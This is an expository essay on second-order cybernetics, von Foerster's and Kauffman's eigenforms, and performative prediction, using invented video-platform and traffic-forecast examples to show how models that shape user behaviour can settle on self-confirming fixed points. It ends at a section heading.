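# Second-order cybernetics and AI systems that change the people they learn from

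## The loop between a predictor and the people it predicts

Many AI systems learn from people whose behaviour those systems have already influenced. A hypothetical video platform, for example, uses a model to predict how long each visitor will watch each video. The platform shows the videos with high predictions more prominently, records how long people watch, and periodically fits a new model to those records. The new model then ranks the videos that people see next. Watch-time prediction is common in industry. *FlowTime* (2026), a paper proposing one method for it, includes tests on data from a short-video service with over 400 million daily users.

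Several bodies of research deal with such loops. Second-order cybernetics, which the physicist Heinz von Foerster and others developed from the late 1960s, studies systems that observe and treats anyone who describes a system as part of that system. Performative prediction, a much newer branch of machine-learning theory, mathematically models predictions that influence what they predict. Researchers who study recommender systems (programs that choose what to show each user) have tried to measure the feedback in experiments. Second-order cybernetics is the oldest and least exact of these approaches, and it is fair to ask what it still offers that the other two do not.

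### The parts of the loop

The loop has five parts. A service that forecasts road traffic has the same five as the video platform, though it behaves very differently.

| Part | Video platform | Traffic service |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Estimates watch time for each visitor and video | Estimates travel time for each road and hour |
| Output | An ordered list of videos | A public forecast |
| Human response | People watch, skip or leave | Drivers keep or change their route |
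| Recorded data | Watch times for the videos on the list | Travel times on the roads |
| Next model | Fits those watch times | Fits those travel times |

Without the last row, a system influences people but does not form a loop with them. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) compares two systems to show the difference. A chat model that keeps no memory can change what a user does, but the user's response does not change how the model behaves later. DRN, a news recommender, does form a loop, because it picks articles, records clicks and return visits, and updates its policy from that history. Over a longer period, the chat model may also be part of a loop. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes feedback in which a model's output influences human behaviour that later enters the training data of future models.

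A closed loop can make a prediction fulfill itself, as these invented numbers show. Suppose videos A and B would each hold the average visitor for 30 seconds in the same place on the page. By chance, the first model predicts 33 seconds for A and 30 for B, so A goes to the top, where any video gains five seconds from its position. The log now has 35 seconds for A and 30 for B. The next model predicts 35 for A, A stays at the top, and the log has 35 again. Anyone checking the predictions against the log would find a small error in the first round and none in the second, and would probably conclude that A is the better video. The log can't correct this mistake because B was never at the top.

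Suppose the traffic service forecasts a jam on a bridge at five o'clock. Enough drivers take the tunnel instead, and the bridge stays clear. The forecast failed because people believed it. If the service simply learns from that day, it forecasts a clear bridge for the next one, the drivers return, and the jam appears.

Accuracy is misleading in both cases. The platform's model scores perfectly even though it ranks two equal videos as unequal. The first traffic forecast scores badly, but it may have correctly predicted what would have happened if nobody had heard it.

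Visitors in the video example watched A for longer because of its position, and their tastes did not change. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* claims that recommenders reinforce people's existing preferences by showing them more of what they select. That would be a second mechanism, and a watch-time log alone is not enough to separate it from the effect of position.

### Feedback from the outside

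The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave cybernetics its name in 1948, defining it as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which information about the results of an action shapes the next action. The standard example is the household thermostat, which Wiener describes in *Cybernetics*. When the room is colder than the desired temperature, the thermostat opens the damper or increases the flow of fuel; when the room is warmer, it does the reverse. Engineers call this negative feedback because it opposes any departure from the desired temperature. But Wiener adds that a badly designed thermostat may send the temperature into violent oscillation.

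The naive traffic service behaves like a badly designed thermostat, overcorrecting one day and undoing the correction the next. The video ranking shows positive feedback, in which a deviation makes itself larger. A chance lead of three seconds grew to five, and stopped growing only because the top position could add no more than five seconds.

This is first-order cybernetics, in which an observer draws the loop and states its goal without including themselves in the drawing. An engineer could use it to draw every row of the table above, including the human response, so the existence of a loop alone is no argument for the newer second-order theory.

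Wiener recognized that scientists cannot always observe a system from outside it. He argued that the great successes of exact science came in fields where the phenomenon is well isolated from the observer. Astronomers are too small to move the stars, and physicists deal with so many atoms that only averages matter to them. The coupling between observer and observed is hardest to reduce in the social sciences. Anthropologists alter the communities they visit, and "an investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the stock market." Wiener concluded that social scientists' results would never be good to more than a few decimal places, because they have only short runs of data and cannot be sure how much of what they observe is an artefact of their own making.

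A large platform has plenty of data, but it has worsened the problem of influencing what it measures, because its own ranking helped to produce nearly all of that data. Collecting more of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of behaviour as shaped by the ranking.

### The observer moves inside

Wiener saw the coupling as an obstacle, but the second-order cyberneticians made it their subject. They usually trace the change to a talk the anthropologist Margaret Mead gave at the first conference of the American Society for Cybernetics in 1967, which was published in 1968, the date usually given. In the closing passage, which the American Society for Cybernetics (2010) has reproduced, Mead asked why the new society should not look at itself "systematically as a system". She asked how many members it wanted, how it would avoid growing steadily older, and whether it should plan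 to disband in ten years. Mead had put a similar proposal to another new society in 1955, and its members had laughed, as Sweeting (2025) recounts in *Planning Organizations in Relation to Their Purposes*.

Von Foerster, who was editing the proceedings, invented the title "Cybernetics of Cybernetics" because he could not reach Mead, who was away on fieldwork. His title shifted the talk's emphasis towards his own interests. According to Sweeting, Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar who was in the audience, thought Mead was asking cyberneticians to take responsibility for how their systems were changing society. Von Foerster cared more about the individual act of observing. Both concerns apply to the video platform. Mead's leads us to ask how the ranking affects its audience, while von Foerster's leads us to ask what the watch-time log describes.

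In von Foerster's definition, the older, first-order kind of cybernetics deals with "observed systems", while the newer kind deals with "observing systems". Scott (2004), in *Second-order Cybernetics*, dates this wording to 1974.

Glanville (2004), in *The purpose of second-order cybernetics*, concludes that control in a thermostat lies between the switch and the boiler and belongs to neither. The switch on the wall turns the boiler on and off, and the heat from the boiler turns the switch, so each controls the other. Glanville says older cyberneticians overlooked this because they thought in terms of energy, and the energy in the returning signal is negligible compared with the heat the boiler supplies. The platform fits this description because the ranking changes what people watch, and what they watch changes the ranking.

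The symmetry is incomplete, though. Someone set the thermostat to 20 degrees, but the boiler has no such setting. Similarly, someone at the platform, not its visitors, chose to predict watch time. Glanville answers that only an outside observer who separates the system from its target can see a goal, so an observer inside cannot tell whether there is one. This seems too strong, because the platform's staff are inside the loop by any second-order standard and can still state their target. The British cybernetician Gordon Pask handled the point better by distinguishing observers who stipulate a system's purpose from observers who stipulate their own.

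Two short sentences express much of the theory. The first is from the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, "Anything said is said by an observer." Von Foerster (1979), in *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, added a corollary, "Anything said is said to an observer." The addition is smaller than it looks, since Maturana (1970), in *Biology of Cognition*, immediately goes on to say that the observer speaks to another observer. But the corollary is more useful for a theory of prediction. A traffic forecast can empty a bridge, but only if drivers hear it. Visitors to the video platform never see the predicted seconds and respond instead to the order of the videos.

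Maturana and von Foerster differ on who counts as an observer. For Maturana, an observer is a human being, a living system. Von Foerster characterises an observer by the ability to make descriptions, so a model that outputs predicted watch times also counts, as do the visitor, the designer and the researcher. This wider sense suits a loop that includes a model, and using it does not require believing that the model experiences anything.

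### Why von Foerster rejected the rule of objectivity

Von Foerster rejected a principle of scientific description that he stated as follows: "The properties of the observer shall not enter the description of his observations." He argued that describing something requires the abilities to observe and to describe. These are properties of the observer, so without them there could be no description. He did not want to replace objectivity with subjectivity either, because he held that the negation of a nonsensical rule is also nonsense. He preferred to ask what properties an observer has. If someone calls a painting obscene, he remarked, we learn a lot about that person and very little about the painting.

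In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, a lecture given in Paris, von Foerster (1991) returned to the rule that scientists should leave the observer out of their theories. He said they had kept to it out of fear, because a theory that includes its own author invites the paradoxes of self-reference. Yet some theories have to include their author. It takes a brain to write a theory of the brain, so a complete theory of the brain would have to account for its own writing. He also objected on moral grounds that objectivity is a popular way of avoiding responsibility, since it reduces the observer to a copying machine, which nobody blames for what it copies.

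This argument against the rule proves less than von Foerster wanted. Every describer has properties, but not every description has to mention them. A table of planetary positions can omit the astronomer's eyesight and native language without loss. Wiener's remarks on coupling supply the missing condition, which is that a description can leave out the observer's properties as long as they make no difference to the thing described. On the video platform they do make a difference. Five of the seconds in "Visitors watch A for 35 seconds" come from the ranking, so the statement is not only about the visitors and the video.

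So the modest version of von Foerster's position holds. When an observer and the people being described strongly influence each other, a description that leaves out the observer is wrong about those people. His moral criticism also holds, because a team that reports "people simply prefer A" is presenting its own decision as the audience's.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026), which applies cybernetics to the evaluation of generative AI, adds a third order for the social and institutional setting in which machines and their observers work. It also describes three loops of learning. For the platform, the first would mean reducing the prediction error, the second asking whether watch time is the right thing to predict, and the third asking whose values made watch time look like the natural choice. Von Foerster told an interviewer in 1991 that a third order would create nothing new, because second-order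 concepts already apply to themselves. He may be right logically, but the question about institutions is worth asking whether or not it is called third-order, and Mead came close to it in 1967.

### Four tests

Someone can accept that the observer is part of the system and still not know what to do with a ranking system. Four tests help to tell whether an approach is useful in practice.

A useful approach should say what to measure. In the example, a good answer would be to show A and B in the same place to comparable groups of visitors and compare the watch times. Merely reminding people who build these systems that data depend on the observer tells them nothing new, because they already know that their logs reflect what the ranking showed. *DADF* (2026), another paper on watch-time prediction, uses a public dataset called KuaiRec with 12.5 million impressions from 7,176 users and 10,728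 videos, roughly one for every six possible pairs of user and video, and notes that this density reduces the gaps that selective exposure leaves in ordinary logs.

An experiment could refute the claim that the top position adds five seconds within a week. Maturana's sentence can't be tested this way, and von Foerster half admitted this when he introduced it with a colleague's remark about how much one can say with a tautology. Scott allows first-order studies to seek falsification as the natural sciences do, but wants them to proceed under a second-order view of the observer. It is much harder to say what evidence would count against that view.

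The description "control is shared" is not enough for a designer to decide what to change. The platform could place some videos at random, retrain less often, or stop using watch time as its target, but these remedies suit different diagnoses.

A mathematical theory already describes this loop, so second-order cybernetics has to show something that theory leaves out, not just rename its results. Von Foerster's account of stable objects as eigenforms, the fixed points of an observer's repeated operations, might do this. So might attention to the people who chose watch time as the metric and who later look at the log and decide that the model is working, since the engineer's diagram usually omits them.

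## Stable objects as fixed points of observation

A creature's movements partly determine what it senses, and what it senses determines how it moves next. Someone who finds a cup in the dark feels the rim curve, follows it with a finger, and soon feels the same things again. Von Foerster based his account of objects on this repetition. He held that what people call an object is whatever stays the same while they go on sensing and moving.

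Von Foerster presented the argument at the University of Geneva in June 1976, for the psychologist Jean Piaget's 80th birthday. The paper, "Objects: Tokens for (Eigen-)Behaviors", is in von Foerster's essay collection *Understanding Understanding* (2003).

### From sensation to object

Let s be a sensation and m a movement. A rule S gives the sensation that follows a movement, so s = S(m), and a rule M gives the movement that follows a sensation, so m = M(s). Substituting the second into the first gives the next sensation, S(M(s)), so each sensation leads to another through movement.

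Von Foerster then took up a scheme of Piaget's for the interaction between a subject and an object. Piaget had listed observations of the subject's own actions separately from observations of objects, and had likewise separated the inferences that coordinate actions from those that coordinate objects. Von Foerster simplified this by putting both kinds of observation into one variable, obs, and both kinds of coordination into one operation, COORD, which turns one observation into the next:

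obs₁ = COORD(obs₀)

obs₂ = COORD(obs₁) = COORD(COORD(obs₀))

If the repetition never ends, the result is

obs∞ = COORD(COORD(COORD(…)))

The starting observation, obs₀, no longer appears. Putting one more COORD in front of an endless row of them changes nothing, so obs∞ = COORD(obs∞). A value that satisfies this equation is a fixed point, because COORD returns it unchanged. Von Foerster called such values eigenvalues, from the German *eigen*, "own", and concluded that objects are "tokens for stable behaviors". Later writers mostly call the fixed point an eigenform and the process that keeps reproducing it an eigenbehaviour.

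His simplest example is the operation "divide by two and add one". Starting from 4, it gives 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Both sequences approach 2, which the operation leaves unchanged. The distance to 2 halves at every step, so ten steps from 4 leave a distance of about 0.002. Anyone who saw only the later numbers would see a steady 2 and could not tell where the sequence started.

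Another example is the sentence "This sentence has … letters", which two numbers make true, thirty-one and thirty-three. Von Foerster found them by trial and error, but they can also be reached by writing in a number, counting the letters, writing in that count, and repeating. Starting with "ten", the counts are 25, 32 and 31, and they stay at 31. Starting with "forty", they are 27 and 33, and they stay at 33. If the wording is "This sentence is composed of … letters", no number makes it true, and the counts starting with "ten" are 34, 41 and 39, after which they alternate between 41 and 39 forever.

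An object that exists only in one person's sensing and moving seems entirely subjective. Von Foerster's answer was that objects become objective when one observer assumes that there is another, similar to themselves, who makes the same assumption. The two reach equilibrium when each one's settled behaviour produces the other's. He illustrated this with the operation exp(cos x), which turns 2.4452 into 0.4643 and 0.4643 back into 2.4452. The operation also has a fixed point at about 1.3029, but it is unstable because a small deviation grows by roughly a quarter at each step until the values alternate between 2.4452 and 0.4643.

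Von Foerster admitted that he had made his point about objects only "suggestively", and that a rigorous version would take more time and space. He also wrote "should there exist values" that satisfy the equation, which leaves open whether any do. The condition is needed because replacing the endless row of operations with obs∞ makes sense only if the repetition settles on a value.

### Kauffman's equation and proof

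The mathematician Louis Kauffman put the idea into one short equation. In Kauffman (2009), *Reflexivity and Eigenform*, it is

O(A) = A

where O is the observer, treated as an operation, and A is the object. The observer acts, and the form of the object comes out unchanged. Kauffman reads the equation in an unusual direction. One would normally start with an object and ask how someone perceives it. He starts with the observer, treats A as the unknown, and asks what an observer built in that way could observe. A brick wall is a solution for a person, who can't walk through it. It isn't one for a neutrino, a particle that passes straight through.

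Kauffman also proves that fixed points exist for every operation in what he calls a reflexive domain. This is a collection in which each member is also an operation on the members, and each operation is also a member. If x and y are members, xy is the result of applying x to y. The proof is very short:

1. Take any operation F.
2. Define a new operation G that applies x to itself and then applies F to the result, so that Gx = F(xx).
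3. Since G is an operation, it is also a member of the domain, and can therefore act on itself.
4. Put G in the place of x. Then GG = F(GG), so GG is a fixed point of F.

Kauffman adapted this argument from a more general result by the mathematician William Lawvere. Kauffman calls G a gremlin because, once it acts on itself, the expansion GG = F(GG) = F(F(GG)) never stops.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third step. Ordinary numbers do not form a reflexive domain, and the operation "add one" leaves no number unchanged. Kauffman avoids this problem by letting the domain grow. Whenever someone defines a process, the process gets a name and joins the domain. A fixed point may then be little more than a new name. *Eigenforms and Quantum Physics* (Kauffman, 2011) gives a clear example. The operation −1/x turns 1 into −1 and −1 back into 1, so repeating it alternates between them forever.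 A fixed point would have to satisfy x² = −1, which no ordinary number does. The imaginary number i is a solution, but the alternating process never reaches it.

A video platform is probably not a reflexive domain. A ranking model can act on a visitor's record, but it's hard to say what it would mean for the record to act on the model, or for a video to act on itself. Kauffman suggests people and companies as possible members of a reflexive domain, but concedes that such situations are very difficult to model mathematically in detail. So the theorem alone is no reason to expect a platform to have fixed points. Whether it has them depends on how the platform and its visitors respond to each other.

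### The same formula, five different results

Kauffman explains endless repetition with a series that many people meet at school:

x = 1 + a + aa + aaa + …

The terms after the first 1 add up to *a* times the whole series, so *x* = 1 + *ax*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 − *a*). When *a* is 1/2, *x* is 2. This is another form of von Foerster's "divide by two and add one", and the partial sums 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 are the numbers his rule produces starting from 1.

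When a is 2, the formula gives −1, but the partial sums are 1, 3, 7 and 15, and they grow without limit. Kauffman explains that if the sum stops at 2^N, it equals −1 + 2^(N+1), so one gets −1 only by ignoring the 2^(N+1) term, which grows with N. He adds that −1 is correct in one sense. A computer limited to four binary digits stores 15 as 1111, and adding 1 gives 0000 because the computer drops the fifth digit, so 1111 behaves as −1 on that machine.

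−1 is also a fixed point, since doubling it and adding one gives −1 again, but values near it move away. For example, −0.99 leads to −0.98, then −0.96, then −0.92. In general, if x* is the fixed point, then x* = 1 + ax*. Subtracting this from the next value, 1 + ax, leaves a(x − x*), so each step multiplies the difference from the fixed point by a.

| a | Fixed point of 1 + ax | Values from a start at 1 | What happens |
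|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Settles at 2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1, 1.99, 2.97, 3.94 | Approaches 100, taking 69 steps to cover half the distance |
| 1 | None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Grows steadily |
| −1 | 1/2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Alternates for ever |
| 2 | −1 | 1, 3, 7, 15 | Grows faster and faster |

### The interest profile as an eigenform

Suppose the video platform has only cooking and football videos, and each visitor's interest profile is the percentage of their recent viewing that went to cooking. The platform uses the profile to recommend videos, the visitor watches some of them, and that viewing determines the next profile. In Kauffman's equation, O would be one full round of recommending and watching, and A would be a profile that the round leaves unchanged.

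Suppose a visitor finds half of their videos by searching, and 40% of those are about cooking. The other half are whatever the list offers. The table shows what happens to the profile under two ways of filling the list, and then for a visitor who never searches. The numbers are invented.

| How the platform fills the list | What the visitor does | Next profile, if the current one is p | Where it settles |
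|---|---|---|---|
| With the same share of cooking as the profile | Half search, half list | 20% plus half of p | 40%, from any start |
| Only with the leading subject in the profile | Half search, half list | 70% if cooking leads, 20% if football leads | 70% or 20%, depending on the start |
| With the same share of cooking as the profile | List only | p | Wherever it started |

When the platform shows only the leading subject, a first profile of 55% becomes 70% and one of 45% becomes 20%, even though the visitor's tastes are the same in both cases. The staff would call the visitor a cooking fan in the first case and a football fan in the second, and every new log would fit the label. Treating the profile as an eigenform explains why two people with identical tastes can have different but equally steady profiles, and why more data doesn't bring those profiles together. The 35 seconds that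 the log kept recording for video A in the earlier example was the same kind of fixed point.

A steady profile can still reflect a taste the visitor already had. In the first row the profile is also an eigenform, and it settles at exactly the 40% that the visitor chooses when searching. The reading establishes only that a profile's steadiness is not evidence that it describes a trait.

The last row is a counterexample to von Foerster's claim that eigenvalues must be separate from one another because any small disturbance either dies out or leads to a different eigenvalue. For a visitor who watches only the list, every percentage is a fixed point and a disturbance persists, so the profile reflects how it began.

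This reading suggests an experiment, though von Foerster did not propose one. The platform could give comparable visitors different starting profiles and see whether the profiles converge. Convergence alone would not prove that the visitors have a trait, since a list of only cooking videos would bring every visitor like this one to 70%. The staff would also have to change how they fill the list. If a profile moves whenever the list changes, at least part of it comes from the platform.

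Piaget's scheme kept the subject's actions separate from the objects, and von Foerster acknowledged that compressing it into obs and COORD lost some "relational fine structure". Treating a full round of recommending and clicking as one operation similarly obscures the difference between the visitor's 40% and the company's rule for filling the list. Without that difference, nobody can tell who is responsible for the 70%.

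The visitor is an observer too. Kauffman compares two people who form images of each other to a pair of facing mirrors, in which each image contains the other. But the visitor sees only the list, not the profile. Von Foerster required each of his two observers to assume that the other was something like itself, and he called their mutual recognition "the origin of ethics". The platform's model includes no such assumption about the visitor, and a platform that profiles its visitors has no equivalent of that recognition. Kauffman (2017) also writes, in *A concise approach to eigenform and reflexivity*, that people produce eigenform models of one another and of themselves while understanding that nobody is identical with their model, and this point does apply here.

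### Whether, when and where a process settles

A proof that a fixed point exists does not show whether a real process reaches it, how long that takes, or which fixed point it reaches if there are several. Supporters of the theory have acknowledged part of this. In *Eigenforms, Interfaces and Holographic Encoding*, Fields, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) agree with von Foerster and Kauffman that eigenforms are inevitable, but add that the proof does not identify which ones. In a commentary on their article, Kauffman grants that a process may have no fixed point at all. He also discusses squaring, which leaves 1 unchanged but never brings any other positive number to 1, however many times it is repeated. Squaring ten times in a row turns 1.01 into about 27,000 and 0.99 into about 0.00003.

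All of these difficulties can arise on the platform. Suppose the company wants variety and fills the list only with whichever subject is behind in the profile. The profile of the visitor who searches half the time then alternates between 70% and 20% forever, because the rule changes every profile, much like the traffic forecasts that kept emptying and refilling the bridge. If the list instead shows only the leading subject, there are two fixed points, and O(A) = A holds equally for both.

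Speed can matter just as much. Suppose the platform copies the profile's share of cooking into the list, and the visitor takes 99 of every 100 videos from it. The profile still settles at 40% eventually, but it takes 69 rounds to get halfway there. That is about ten weeks if the platform updates the profile daily and nearly six years if it does so monthly. Over six years, the company would add videos and rewrite its ranking, and the visitor would probably want other things, so Kauffman's simplifying assumption that the operation stays the same over time wouldn't hold.

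Fields and colleagues partly fill this gap with evolution. They argue that the objects an organism perceives encode the likely consequences of its actions for its survival, not the structure of the world. Organisms whose perceptions are useful are more likely to survive. A true eigenform would take infinitely many repetitions, so finite organisms reach only approximations. The evolutionary argument gives a reason for some eigenforms to persist in living things, but it is hard to apply to profiles, because a poor profile does not put the platform out of business and the company decides which profiles are good enough.

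Predicting where a loop will settle requires knowing how strongly each side responds to the other, as the multiplier a shows in Kauffman's series. Performative prediction gives conditions on these responses for retrained models and defines its own kind of fixed point, the performatively stable model.

### The constructivists' reply

Constructivists, who hold that observers construct the world they perceive, can answer these complaints by saying that the theory is meant to explain how something becomes an object for an observer, not to forecast. Kauffman's own remarks support this answer. In his commentary he calls the endless form "an abduction", meaning an imaginative leap to something the operation leaves unchanged, and denies that anyone has performed infinitely many operations. He also says that *Reflexivity and Eigenform* offers only "conceptual tools" and does not yet deal with the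 actual situation of people who are part of what they study. On this view, the −1 in the series was never meant to predict where the partial sums would go.

The theory need not imply that observers can make up whatever they like. In *Eigenform*, Kauffman says that he does not mean to deny an underlying reality from which objects come. Von Foerster was less cautious, arguing in a talk published in 1984 that order and disorder are inventions of the observer. His example was the sequence 8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2, 0, which looks random until one spells out the numbers in English and sees that they are in alphabetical order. When Karl Pribram of Stanford Medical School asked why, if this was so, things happened in the laboratory that surprised him, von Foerster replied, "You even invent your surprises."

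That avoids the question, and his own 1976 paper contains the material for a better answer. The rule S, which leads from movement to sensation, depends on the world as well as on the observer, so people can choose how to move but not what they will then feel. Similarly, the platform's staff can choose any rule for the list, but not the 40% that the visitor brings to the search box. An eigenform depends on both the observer's actions and the world's response, so it can surprise the observer who helped to produce it.

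The reply is fair to von Foerster and Kauffman, but not everyone who uses their ideas can give it. Riegler and Füllsack's 2017 special issue, *Eigenbehavior*, has 35 articles and commentaries in fields from physics to musicology. In *Thinking in Eigenbehaviors as a Transdisciplinary Approach*, the two editors concede that a common method has yet to take shape, but they expect the idea to lead to new technologies for designing and modifying behaviour. *Exploring the theoretical and practical implications of eigenbehavior* applies the idea to ecosystem management, using a simulation with many interacting agents. The programmer of a simulation has to specify how each agent responds, which is the information that O(A) = A omits. Anyone who wants to modify behaviour needs the same information to know whether the new behaviour will last.

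## Performative prediction: retraining on data the model has changed

Economists were studying forecasts that change their own outcomes decades before von Foerster wrote about objects. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. He held that publishing an authoritative forecast necessarily invalidates it, because people act on it and change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the machine-learning research on this problem, opens with his argument. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, which he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. In his best-known example, a sound bank fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money.

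### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Two papers published in 1954 challenged Morgenstern's conclusion. Both examined whether forecasters could allow for the public's reaction and publish a forecast that still came true. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a forecast can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Simon had learned of the problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*).

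Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and gains another 0.2 points for each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 52% then produces a result of 52.4%, so it is wrong, while a forecast of 52.5% produces a result of 52.5%.

Let ŷ be the forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome that follows it, both between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. Simon's argument can be drawn in a square, with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side and a diagonal where the two are equal. The curve of R starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast comes true. For forecasts of many quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

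The bridge from the earlier example has such a forecast too. Suppose a forecast of no delay leads to a delay of 20 minutes, and each extra minute in the forecast sends enough drivers to the tunnel to cut the delay by 1.5 minutes. A forecast of 20 minutes then eliminates the delay, but a forecast of 8 minutes produces a delay of 20 − 1.5 × 8 = 8 minutes. Morgenstern was therefore wrong to think that publishing a forecast must make it wrong.

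However, a service that publishes yesterday's delay as today's forecast will not arrive at the correct forecast of 8 minutes. If it starts with 9 minutes, it then publishes 6.5, 10.25, 4.6 and 13.1, and a few days later it alternates between 0 and 20. As Perdomo points out, Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct forecast exists but left open how to compute it.

Their proof nevertheless had a large influence on economics. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), John Muth built on it in 1961 for the theory of rational expectations, although Modigliani and Simon disliked that theory. Later critics objected that human reactions are rarely continuous, which also turned out to matter in machine learning.

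### A model that changes its own data

Machine learning theory long assumed that a model can't affect the source of its data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) dropped that assumption and kept the rest of the theory. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance" is a sentence, such as "I apologize", that performs an action instead of describing one.

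A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that determine its predictions. The distribution map D takes each model θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying it. On the video platform, D(θ) would describe which videos people see under θ's ranking and how long they watch them. A loss function scores each prediction against the outcome, and lower scores are better. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of model θ on the data that people produce under model φ. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that people produce under that same model, Risk(θ, D(θ)).

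There are now two ways for a model to be best:

- θ is performatively stable if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every other model θ′.
- θ is performatively optimal if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every other model θ′.

The definitions differ only in the last D. The platform can test for stability by comparing all models on the data it already has. It could test for optimality only if it knew what data each rival model would have produced, and it has deployed very few of them.

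Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their example carries over to videos. Suppose that without any influence, visitors would finish 70% of the cooking videos they start. Suppose also that every ten points by which the model's prediction exceeds 50% raise the real figure by two points, because the platform promotes what it expects people to finish. A model that predicts 70% will see 74% in its log. The next model predicts 74% and sees 74.8%. Retraining approaches 75%, where prediction and outcome agree. (Football videos, in this example, are the mirror image, with 30% in place of 70%.)

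That model is stable, with a squared loss of 0.1875. The optimal model has a lower loss, 0.1833, even though it predicts about 83% and visitors then finish only about 77%. The overestimate makes visitors' behaviour slightly more one-sided and so easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the prediction error raises it. A platform that minimises performative risk therefore has a reason to steer its visitors.

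Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data never contradict them. The opening example of videos A and B fits this description. Predicting 35 seconds for A and 30 for B is performatively stable, but so is the reverse, because whichever video is on top gains the five seconds. The starting point decides which outcome the platform reaches, and so which video gets the extra time. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) argues that this kind of arbitrariness has an advantage, because a system that only fits its latest data makes honest predictions and does not choose among fixed points to serve any goal.

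### When retraining settles

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues says when repeated retraining reaches a stable model. It uses three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the model affects the data. If two models differ by a distance r, their data differ by at most εr. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
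- Smoothness, L, limits how strongly the data affect the fit. Moving a data point by r changes the slope of the loss by at most Lr.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss. A loss with a high γ has a steep-sided valley around its lowest point.

If ρ = εL/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most ρ.

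The proof compares two models a distance r apart:

1. Deploying them produces data that differ by at most εr.
2. These data change the slope of the loss by at most Lεr.
3. In a valley with curvature of at least γ, such a change can move the lowest point by at most Lεr/γ, which is ρr.
4. The two retrained models are therefore at most ρr apart. When ρ is below 1, every round brings them closer, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees a single point to which they all converge.

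When ρ is 1/2, seven rounds remove more than 99% of the starting error, but when ρ is 0.99, the same reduction can take 459 rounds. A company that can estimate ε can use the theorem to calculate, before deploying a model, how many rounds this could take.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that dropping any one of the conditions can make retraining fail. In one of their counterexamples, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is εθ, and the loss is the outcome times the prediction, so the loss has no curvature. The only stable model is 0. If the current model is even slightly positive, the best fit to its data is −1. The best fit to the data from −1 is 1, so retraining alternates between the two forever, however small ε is. When ρ is above 1, the guarantee no longer holds, but particular platforms may still settle, because ε, L and γ all describe worst cases.

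A stable model is guaranteed to exist under much weaker conditions than those that guarantee retraining will converge to one. It is enough for the loss to be convex and continuous, the parameters to stay within a closed and bounded range, and ε to be finite, however large. This is the machine-learning version of Simon's drawing. When the loss is strongly convex, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε, so if a model has little influence, a stable one is nearly as good as the best.

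### When no single model is stable

The condition on ε excludes jumps, which are common where people act on a cutoff. In Wisconsin, for example, schools help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence that students just below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than those just above it. A tiny change in the prediction can therefore move a student across the cutoff and change the outcome a lot.

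The simplest example of such a failure is the bridge with a probability as the forecast. Let θ be the published probability of a jam. If θ exceeds 1/2, drivers avoid the bridge and there is no jam (outcome 0). Otherwise they use it and it jams (outcome 1). A forecast of 1 produces outcome 0, so the retrained model forecasts 0, which produces outcome 1, and the forecasts alternate forever. No forecast is stable, because retraining moves any forecast above 1/2 to 0 and any other forecast to 1. Retraining therefore performs as badly as possible, with a squared loss of 1 every day. Always publishing 1/2 would give the minimum loss, 1/4, but the bridge would then jam daily and any retraining would move the forecast to 1.

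Even when a stable model exists, finding it can be too hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the task is PPAD-complete once ρ exceeds 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Finding a stable model is among the hardest problems in the class, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone. This holds even for squared loss and a population that reacts by a linear rule plus a constant. When high precision is required, it holds for ρ only very slightly above 1.

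Their argument for the general case starts with any continuous operation T on a bounded set of models, and a public that responds to model x with data lying a small part of the way from x to T(x). Under squared loss, retraining moves the model to exactly that point, so the model is stable only if T(x) = x. Any method for finding a stable model would therefore also find a fixed point of T. Because the public pulls the model only slightly towards T(x), ρ stays close to 1.

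A forecaster with one number to publish and a continuous response can close in on Simon's crossing point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. But for models with many parameters, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that every method needs exponentially many rounds of refitting in the worst case.

### Randomising over models

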